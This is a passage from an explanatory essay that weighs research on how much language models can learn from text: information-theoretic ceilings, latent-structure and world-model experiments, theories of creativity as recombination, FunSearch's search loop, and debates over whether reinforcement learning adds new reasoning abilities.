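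The theorem puts a ceiling on p, the probability of guessing the meaning correctly. If there are n possible meanings, then

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(n − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. In the example, n is 4 and log₂ 3 is about 1.58. Because p is on both sides, we have to search for the largest value that satisfies the formula, and it turns out to be about 0.81. (At that value H₂(p) is 0.70, and 1 − 0.30/1.58 gives 0.81 again.)

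This is well above one half because the formula depends on the amount of uncertainty but not on how it is spread across the meanings. If one meaning had an 81% chance and the other three had about 6% each, the uncertainty would also be one bit, and the best guesser would be right 81% of the time. So the best possible guesser may fall far short of the ceiling.

The ceiling applies to any program, however much it is trained, because a program can't extract more information about the speaker's meaning from an utterance than the utterance contains.

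### Missing pronouns and coloured chips

Cheng and Cotterell tested the theorem on subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun if the listener can work it out, so someone who has just had dinner with a friend can ask, in effect, "Have chewing gum?" The dataset contained 904,996 short utterances with one pronoun each, which the speakers had dropped in 20.3% of cases. The researchers gave language models utterances without the rest of the scene, and trained probes to identify from the models' internal states which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant.

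A simple rule is to use the pronoun if the utterance contains one and otherwise guess "I", the most common pronoun. This rule is right 85% of the time, and none of the six models did much better. All of them stayed below the theoretical ceiling, which Cheng and Cotterell give as 93% in a figure and 94% in the text. These scores make the task look easier than it is, because nearly 80% of the utterances contain the answer. When the pronoun is missing, the simple rule is right only about a quarter of the time, and even the ceiling corresponds to about two-thirds.

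The ceiling may be a little too low, because Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for no pronoun. This ignores any clues in the other words, so someone who used the whole sentence could in principle exceed it.

Their other test on natural language uses a game in which two people look at the same three coloured chips, and one describes a chip so that the other can pick it out. The models got only the description, such as "Darkish red", from each of 38,975 successful rounds, so their task was much harder than that of the human listeners, who could see the chips. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the right colour, in a space where each of three dimensions runs from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling was 0.70, and again no model exceeded it.

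The models in these tests had only 2 to 14 billion weights, and Cheng and Cotterell think that stronger ones might get closer to the ceiling. Reading the previous line can also get a reader past the ceiling, because it applies to an utterance on its own and the context C includes the earlier conversation. A language model usually gets some of that context, since it reads whole documents rather than isolated sentences. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work. They have shown a limit on what anyone can learn about an utterance's meaning from that utterance alone, but the essayist needs a limit on what anyone can learn from all texts together.

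### Many shadows of the same object

The essayist's comparison with shadows suggests why the second kind of limit is much harder to establish. A ball and an upright tin can both cast a round shadow when lit from directly above, so you can't tell them apart by that shadow. When lit from the side, the can casts a rectangle. Hospital scanners use the same principle to build a three-dimensional picture of a body from flat X-ray measurements taken at many angles.

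Different objects can cast the same shadow, but several shadows together can be enough to identify the object. Similarly, knowing that two whole numbers add up to 7 isn't enough to identify them, but if you also know that the first is one more than the second, they must be 4 and 3.

Weak evidence adds up in a similar way. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. A single flip tells you very little because both coins can land heads. But if you flip it a hundred times and get 70 heads, the evidence favours the biased coin by a factor of

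(0.7/0.5)^70 × (0.3/0.5)^30 ≈ 3,700

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can combine evidence scattered across their training data. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, extra training on statements about places with made-up names. One statement gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. That distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a second distance from another city usually narrows it to two points, and a third picks out one of them. The model saw about 5,000 statements for each place, all involving known cities at least 2,000 km away, and no statement gave the place's real name.

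After this training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris. Without any of the training statements in the prompt, it also beat the baseline on questions about which country the place was in and what people ate there. In other tasks, models shown only single coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models shown only a function's inputs and outputs could often write its definition. The ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better on every task where the researchers compared the two.

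The model learned something that no document in its training data stated. It already knew about Paris, so this isn't an impressive discovery.

### When more text doesn't help

This kind of inference works only if the texts share a source and give different information about it. The statements about City 50337 all depended on the same location. If each had been about a different unknown city, the model couldn't have located any of them. And if they had all given the distance from Sydney, even a million statements would only have narrowed the location down to a circle.

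The same is true in general. If texts T₁ to Tₙ reflect only some part of M, which we can call g(M), then

H(M | T₁, …, Tₙ) ≥ H(M | g(M))

however large n is. The essayist is therefore right about any part of a thought that never affects what anyone writes. An engineer who feels uneasy about a bridge but writes the usual report leaves no evidence of the unease.

More text also doesn't help if everyone leaves out the same thing. If no grandmaster's writing reflects the feeling that a position is dangerous, reading a thousand of their chess books won't reveal it. But readers can learn about something nobody describes if it affects what people write. If uneasy engineers order more inspections, someone who reads enough reports can learn something about what makes engineers uneasy.

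How much the texts can reveal also depends on what the reader is trying to learn. An engineer's reason for writing one sentence on one day may have left only that sentence as evidence, so Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling applies. But thousands of engineers share the same facts about how bridges behave and the same methods for reasoning about them, and their reports show both from many angles. Someone could learn from these reports how to assess a bridge that none of the engineers had ever seen, and still not know what the engineer who wrote "The bridge isn't safe" had in mind. A graph of the right kind is enough to assess a new bridge, even if it isn't any writer's own.

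Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, proved a theorem about when predicting the next token is enough to learn such a shared source. They assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a mood, generate the text, and they allow different combinations of concepts to generate the same text. If f(x) is the vector a trained model computes from a text x, then under certain conditions

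f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the possible combinations of concepts, A is a fixed table of numbers, and b is a fixed vector. So the model's internal state reflects how probable the hidden concepts are, even though nobody labelled them in training.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The model has to predict as well as possible, which takes enough data and a large enough network, and the tokens have to be sufficiently varied. (*Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which describes the same relationship between a model's representations and hidden concepts, also assumes a diversity condition.) The approximation also becomes accurate only as the text comes close to determining which concepts produced it. So although the theorem doesn't require a one-to-one process, it guarantees little about a sentence with two equally likely meanings. Liu and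 colleagues point out that a speaker's intent or tone may not show in the text at all.

### Keeping several possibilities open

If rust and lorries are equally likely to be behind a sentence, a good predictor should keep both possibilities open, because the next sentence could be about either. The essayist instead describes a model as settling on the most probable structure. To test whether models keep both possibilities open, researchers generate the text themselves so that they know its hidden source.

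Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and produce a token with each move. One of their examples produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. A reader who comes in partway through doesn't know where the machine is in this cycle, but can update the probabilities after each digit:

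| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0 could have been the fixed digit or the random one, but the 1 after it removes all doubt.

Each row of the table is called a belief state. The top and bottom rows give the same chance, one half, that the next digit is 0. But a reader who has seen 0 and then 1 can be certain that the digit after next is 0, while a reader who has seen nothing can't. A model that stored only its prediction for the next token would lose this difference.

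Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of more complicated machines. One machine has three hidden states, and its belief states form an intricate fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Using a linear probe, the researchers found the same fractal in the network's internal state, although the network had seen only the machine's output. With another machine, many different belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

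These machines had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues also note that infinitely many different machines can produce the same stream of text, so a network can learn at most a minimal machine that would produce it. No amount of text can reveal which of those machines was the source, but they differ only in ways that never affect the text.

More recently, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Without further training, the language models' internal states came to encode the belief states, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief with a different one, the language models' predictions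 shifted to fit the new belief.

The researchers chose machines with fairly predictable output, and they can't rule out that the models represent something else from which a probe can calculate the beliefs. The models also used this information imperfectly. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions, for example, were typically about as accurate as those of a simple program that looks back only about four letters.

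### A hidden pattern in ordinary-looking text

A long string of letters isn't much like human writing. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text that was closer to it. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while software pushed its internal state in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions formed a ring, and at each token there was a 5% chance of moving to a neighbour, so direction 3 could be followed by 2 or 4 but not by 7. The documents looked natural and never mentioned the directions. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-weight model only on these documents.

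A probe of the new model's internal state identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the process completely. The model had also learned something about the order of the ring. Jerpelea compared all 2,520 ways of arranging the eight directions in a ring, and the true order fitted the model's representations best. When Jerpelea trained another model on text in which any direction could follow any other, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

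The ring could have appeared simply because the model retained the previous direction for a few tokens, which would blur together its representations of neighbouring directions. To test this, Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first change of direction, and the true order still ranked first. The ring explained just 38% of the variation between the eight representations, so it was far from the only pattern in them.

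This experiment is the closest of these to the dispute over the serialisation argument. The model learned the order of the ring from how the text tended to change across many documents, although no sentence stated it. But Jerpelea's software influenced every token after a short opening, whereas a writer's private thoughts may not affect the text at all.

### Reconstructing an Othello board

Some of the earliest evidence that models recover hidden structure came from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. A game record lists where the players put their discs, but not which discs flipped. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on such records and found that its internal state represented the whole board. When they changed the board in that internal state, the model's predicted moves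 changed too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and reported that the models recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

A single game record fits only one board, since anyone who knows the rules can replay the game. The record doesn't include the rules, so the model has to work them out from many games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) made the records themselves ambiguous by training models on two versions of the game at once. In one version a move flips all the trapped discs, and in the other only the outermost two, so the same list of moves can produce two different boards.

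A model does best on an ambiguous list by weighing the two versions. If they are equally likely, and the legal moves are a and b in one version and b, c and d in the other, the model should give b a probability of ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 5/12. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is ideal, the models scored above 0.98. Chawla and colleagues also made a model favour one set of rules by changing its state in the middle layers.

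The researchers also trained a model on both ordinary Othello and a version with the squares' names scrambled. The model learned the same structure under both sets of names. Its representations of the two boards had a similarity of only 0.03 before the researchers rotated one to line up with the other, and 0.98 afterward. Random representations aligned in the same way had a similarity of 0.68.

But a model can represent the board without relying on it for new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models generalised after a little training on new tasks whose answers depended on the board. A model that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same board, and usually differently if they don't. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike and 0.62 for treating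 games with different boards differently. One that started from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game hadn't helped.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still drew a board with the right legal moves. It had apparently kept as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

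Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with planets. They used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems, then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planet positions, totaling 20 billion tokens. The model almost perfectly predicted the positions of planets in solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999.

Next, they trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model that had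 the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions may not have contained enough information to recover the whole formula. But that doesn't explain why the model got the effect of distance wrong. The data contained millions of examples of one law, and people had needed far fewer observations to work out how gravity depends on distance. So even when texts contain the information, a model may not extract it if it can predict well without it.

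Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any others. The model never fully learned which bins were close together, so it had little chance of working out distances.

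In a simplified version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues gave coordinates to the model as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which made it better at recovering from its own errors. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, it encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. With only two positions, the model encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

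Two positions are enough for Newton's approach because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now.

A transformer can therefore learn to represent gravitational force from positions alone, but in this experiment the representation was precise only when the researchers restricted the model's input. The model that used ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so training for prediction did not push it to represent force instead. Representing force would be more useful for a new kind of problem, such as predicting the path of a probe that passes close to two planets, where a single ellipse no longer works.

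Language models don't have to discover Newton's law like this, because people have written about it at length. The experiments matter more for structure that nobody has described yet. Even the model that encoded the force didn't produce a law, and the researchers found the force inside it only because they already knew what to look for.

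## Does a new idea need more than recombination?

The serialisation argument doesn't justify the step from "a model can't recover the writer's thought" to "a model can't originate ideas". One way to test that step is to apply it to people, who also learn from text.

### People receive only the line too

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from G. S. Carr's *Synopsis*, a book that lists about 5,000 results with little or no proof. He had no way to recover the missing reasoning, so he derived the results in his own way and went on to produce thousands more, many of them new.

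Ramanujan is a real-life version of the student who reads Darwin. Both cases illustrate the parity objection that any limit serialisation puts on a model also applies to a human reader.

The natural reply is that people don't only read, but also perceive things, act on them and have something to lose. Ramanujan had counted real objects long before he opened Carr's book. These are real differences between people and models, although they have nothing to do with lines and graphs. Anyone who makes this reply also has to explain how perception, action and stakes each help someone have a new idea.

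Perception supplies information that nobody has written down. A chemist can notice that a flask is the wrong colour even if no paper mentions it. *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal*, a forum post that mostly defends language models, concedes that human sensory experience may cover a much larger space than words do. Perception is a big advantage in chemistry, but it does less to explain how Ramanujan found his infinite series, which nobody can see or touch.

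Action lets people test their ideas. Ramanujan worked through numerical examples, which could show him that a formula was wrong. A program can run that kind of test as well as a person can.

According to *a compression of a compression*, having something at stake matters for two reasons. People who make a bad decision get fired or lose money, and the regret improves their next decision. They are also answerable for the result. Reinforcement learning roughly reproduces the first effect in a model, since failed attempts change its weights. Nothing makes the model answerable, which is a good reason not to let it decide whom to fire. But the validity of a proof doesn't depend on whether its author had anything to lose. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, go further and reject the view that only someone with distinctive cognitive capacities, such as awareness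 of their own thinking, can properly be credited with a discovery.

### The case that originality is recombination

Some defenders of language models accept that models recombine and reply that people do nothing else. David Hume wrote in 1748 that the mind's creative power is only that of "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses provide. His example was a golden mountain, which joins two familiar ideas. He admitted an exception, which was that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade.

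The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own discoveries in similar terms in 1908. One sleepless night, he wrote, ideas rose in crowds and collided until pairs locked together. But he thought making combinations was the easy part. Almost all combinations are useless, so inventing means choosing the useful ones, and he credited that choice to an unconscious sense of mathematical beauty. In *The Act of Creation* (1964), Arthur Koestler added that the best combinations connect frames of thought that people normally keep apart. One of his examples was Gutenberg, who connected the wine press with the making of seals.

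Hume, Poincaré and Koestler relied on anecdote and introspection. Patents allow a more systematic test, because the US Patent Office classifies whatever is new in each invention with codes from a fixed list. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of certain superconductors in measuring and testing. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, analysed patents from 1790 to 2010:

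- 77% of the patents have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but the share has since fallen to about 12%.
- For every 100 new patents, about 60 new combinations of codes appear. The other 40 or so patents reuse a combination that an earlier patent already had. This ratio has been stable for almost two centuries.
- New codes have become rare since about 1870, while patents and combinations have kept growing together.

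The list's 161,000 or so codes can form about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion triples, so combinations will not run out. Most of them would be useless, such as an espresso-making toothbrush, an example from Youn and colleagues.

These figures probably overstate the case for recombination. An examiner has to describe each invention with existing codes unless the invention seems to need a new one, so a new principle can look like a combination of old ones. The Patent Office also reclassifies old patents whenever it adds a code. Someone also had to invent the things the codes stand for, though defenders of recombination can answer that those inventions were combinations too. A laser, for instance, requires highly reflective cavities, a pure enough material to amplify the light, and a light source of the right wavelength.

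Scientific papers show a similar pattern. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues studied the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals a paper cited, they calculated whether the pair occurred together more or less often than chance would predict. About 9% of papers that combined mostly conventional pairs with a few very unusual ones became hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. For papers with neither feature, the figure was about 2%. Citations are an imperfect measure of originality, but this result is what you would expect if good new ideas are mostly familiar material with something unexpected added.

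None of this helps much until someone specifies what the elements are and what one may do with them. If the elements are letters, every book is a recombination of the alphabet. If negating a statement is allowed, then Lobachevsky's geometry, one of Boden's examples of changing the rules, is a recombination of Euclid's axioms with one of them denied. On this broad definition, "it only recombines" is true of both models and people and doesn't limit either. A narrower definition, such as "it only averages what it has read", does set a limit, but then the evidence from patents and papers doesn't support the claim as an account of human originality.

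### An axiom that the data didn't demand

General relativity is a good test of the narrower claim, because Albert Einstein had almost no data pointing towards it. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses this history to argue that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, one of the three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says that models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but can't make the abductive jump from experience to new axioms.

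In 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was doing very well. The only known failure was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Newton's theory also contained a coincidence. A body's inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how hard it is to accelerate, while its gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. If g is the strength of gravity, a falling body's acceleration is

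a = (m_g / mᵢ) × g

All bodies fall at the same rate only if the ratio is the same for all of them. By then experimenters had found that it was, to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain why.

Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, so they seem to fall at the same rate. The physicist cannot distinguish this from gravity from inside the box. Einstein took the effects of acceleration and gravity to be the same thing, which made the equality of inertial and gravitational mass a necessity instead of a coincidence. This became the equivalence principle, one of the foundations of general relativity, which he completed in November 1915.

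Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would never have arrived at general relativity, because the errors of Newton's theory were already close to zero. It would have patched the old theory with something like the hypothetical planet Vulcan. The evidence that confirmed Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight by the sun, mostly came later. But Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then rejected them because of a mistaken assumption and lost two years. A model might be good at finding that kind of mistake.

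The argument works well against programs that fit formulas to measurements, like the planet-predicting models that Vafa and colleagues studied. It's weaker against language models, which learn from what physicists wrote as well as what they measured. Books of the time discussed the equality of the two masses, which holds to one part in a billion. They also described electromagnetism in terms of fields, which was hard to reconcile with Newton's instant action at a distance. Zahavy accepts that a model could find such a contradiction by searching the literature. A contradiction or a coincidence this close can prompt a new theory even when every prediction of the existing one is accurate.

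Zahavy replies that finding a contradiction is different from inventing the axiom that removes it, and attributes the axiom to Einstein's ability to simulate the bodily feeling of falling. Part of the evidence is Einstein's statement that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. But Nisbett and Wilson's work is a reason to be careful with anyone's account of how they reached a conclusion, including Einstein's. The thought experiment also gave him no new observation. Its premises fit in a few sentences, and a reader can follow them to the conclusion without having been in a falling lift.

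So Zahavy identifies something difficult but doesn't show that text can't teach it. Physics before 1915 is a natural subject for testing this with a model trained only on old text. Zahavy proposes a model that can run physical simulations as a remedy, but only for the physical sciences, and leaves open what would play the same role in mathematics.

### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, reached a more general limit with a short calculation. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains it using the words "The cat sat on the". The continuation "mat" fits well but surprises nobody, while "growling cloud" is surprising but makes no sense. Cropley gives effectiveness, E, and novelty, N, scores from 0 to 1 and multiplies them to get creativity, C. He assumes that in a language model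 each is the reverse of the other:

C = E × N, with N = 1 − E, so C = E(1 − E) = ¼ − (E − ½)²

The squared term can't be negative, so C is at most 0.25, when E and N are both 0.5. An output with an effectiveness of 0.9 scores 0.09. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity. According to the University of South Australia (2025), he concludes that models of the current design can never reach professional standards.

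The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that N = 1 − E, which would also limit Shakespeare to 0.25. Cropley avoids this by applying the assumption only to models, on the grounds that models pick probable words and that probable words are the effective ones. But the probability a model assigns to a word doesn't measure how well the result serves its purpose. The correct last line of a difficult calculation is effective even if the model gave it a low probability.

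A text can also be very improbable as a whole even when each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. If a model gives every token in a 200-token passage a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. That doesn't make the passage original, but it does show that novelty can't be judged one token at a time.

There is still a trade-off behind Cropley's assumption. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found a correlation of −0.49 between the originality and usefulness of people's answers when the task was to think of unusual uses for ordinary objects. Cropley's formula requires a correlation of −1. At −0.49, differences in usefulness account for only about a quarter of the variation in originality (0.49² = 0.24), so many answers could be both original and useful.

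The trade-off also shifts from one model to another. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and Pan (2025) measured originality as the share of short word sequences that didn't occur in a model's training data. They asked models from two families with public training data to complete stories, write poems and find creative uses for tools. Changing how they sampled from a model made its output more original but lower in quality. Larger models and further training, however, improved the best available combinations of originality and quality. This finding is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling of 0.25.

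Word sequences are a crude measure of originality, though. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that people judged the vast majority of highly unusual expressions not to be creative, and that some creative expressions used quite predictable wording. People also judged human expressions creative more often than those of any model tested, including GPT-5. So models may well have been less creative than good writers, as Cropley says, but for reasons other than the one his formula gives.

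### Generating ideas and keeping the good ones

Cropley's formula describes what happens when a model writes one answer and nobody checks it. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the missing check is the real problem. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system has to produce different options, test them, and keep using the ones that work. Evolution and the scientific method both work this way.

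Sutton argues that a model that only generates text can produce variations but can't tell which are good. A good new idea may appear, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost". This is close to Poincaré's view that inventing means choosing.

Reliable evaluation can greatly improve the chance of getting a good idea from a model. Suppose that one in every thousand of a model's attempts at a problem succeeds. Someone who picks an attempt at random has a 0.1% chance of getting a good one. With a reliable checker and 5,000 attempts from the same model, the chance of finding at least one good one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%.

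Retention can matter even more. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, you can leave that dial alone, move on to the next, and open the lock in at most 100 tries. This works only because the clicks reveal partial success. A lock that gave no sign until all ten dials were right could still take up to ten billion tries.

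Sutton thinks some machines do have these abilities. He gives AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code as examples of systems capable of true discovery, because a game, a proof checker or a program's tests can evaluate what they produce. Claude Code is a language model working with tools, so his objection is to language models on their own. Even that objection needs some qualification, since a model that writes out its reasoning can notice its own mistakes. But it checks its work with the same weights that produced the mistake, and may make the same mistake again.

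Sutton also doubts that imitating people helps much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that learning from text gives a model a good starting point, because the model can then get some answers right and learn from them. Sutton disagreed, but at least one well-known search system seems to support Patel's view.

### How a search loop found something new

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called FunSearch, which they applied to the cap set problem, among others. The problem is to collect as many strings of a given length as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, without including a forbidden triple. Three different strings form a forbidden triple if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For example, 00, 01 and 02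 form a forbidden triple because their first digits are all the same and their second digits are all different.

An easy but mediocre solution is to take every string that contains only 0s and 1s. Three different strings of this kind can't form a forbidden triple, because they must differ at some position, and two digits aren't enough for all three to be different there. For strings of length three, this method gives 2³ = 8 strings, and adding any other string would complete a forbidden triple, yet the best possible collection has 9. For strings of length eight, it gives 256, and mathematicians had found a collection of 496.

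Romera-Paredes and colleagues didn't ask the language model for a collection of strings. They asked it for a short program that gives each string a priority, and the loop worked as follows:

1. People write a fixed program that goes through the strings in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. They also write the checker, which counts the strings in the resulting collection.
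2. The system takes two earlier priority programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first.
3. The language model writes a new version that continues the series.
4. The checker runs the new version. If it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid collection, the system throws it away.
5. Otherwise, the system stores the program in the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

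The database consists of separate groups of programs. From time to time, the system empties the worst half of the groups and restarts them from the best programs in the others, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

After about a million attempts, FunSearch found a collection of 512 strings of length eight. The largest known collection of this kind had 496, so the new one wasn't in the training text or the prompt. The language model's weights didn't change during the search. The model wrote variations of programs, the checker evaluated them, and the database kept the good ones.

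The model's training on human text still mattered. Random changes to a program nearly always break it, but a model trained on a lot of code can suggest changes that make sense. This supports Patel's suggestion that imitation provides a useful starting point. It also fits the patent evidence, where people too work with a tiny, sensible fraction of the possible combinations.

The people mattered too, because they chose the problem, wrote the checker and decided that the model should work on priorities. In Zahavy's view, later systems such as AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind search system, still improve something within a fixed framework and need a score to guide them, whereas Einstein had no score. The van der Schaar Lab, a machine-learning research group, similarly suggests that models can recombine ideas and explore solutions to a defined problem but struggle to revise the problem itself.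 Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* reports that Roberta Raileanu, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, said researchers are good at searching for anything they can measure but don't yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good.

This limit is serious, but much narrower than the claim that models can't originate ideas. A checker can show that a collection has 512 strings, but not that cap sets are worth studying. People also find it hard to judge what is worth studying, and have often needed decades to agree.

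### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning carries out the same three steps during training. The model's attempts provide the variation, the scores provide the evaluation, and the changes to the weights retain what worked. One of the main disputes about how current models work is whether reinforcement learning gives them new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

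Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The usual score is pass@1, which measures reliability. With a large k, the measure shows which problems are within the model's reach at all. An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how the two can come apart:

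| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its lead. They concluded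 that this kind of training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. However, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the standard method has trouble with the hardest problems. It compares several attempts at the same problem and gives each one an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

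advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.65 and the others about −0.38 each. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. In Sutton's terms, there is evaluation but no successful variation to keep.

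Cai and colleagues got around this by giving models worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then training them with reinforcement learning, and repeating the process for three rounds. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models' scores, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So a model can get past its starting limits with very little help. But the help came from a teacher, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about learning from stronger models.

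Others think that reinforcement learning can combine existing skills into new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on sub-tasks a model can already solve lets it construct chains of reasoning that were absent before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each of them right 10% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is practically zero. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, so whether this counts as a new ability is the same dispute as whether recombining old ideas can produce a new one.

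It also shows why the phrase "already in the base model" is imprecise. A model gives almost any string of tokens some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write almost any proof. Yue and colleagues recognise this, and point out that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. Falling behind the base model at 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a trained model learned nothing new. It may fall behind because it tends to repeat one approach, which makes its attempts less varied.

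Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with its trained version token by token. They used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions again, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. Changing only about 4% of the tokens in this way raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning.

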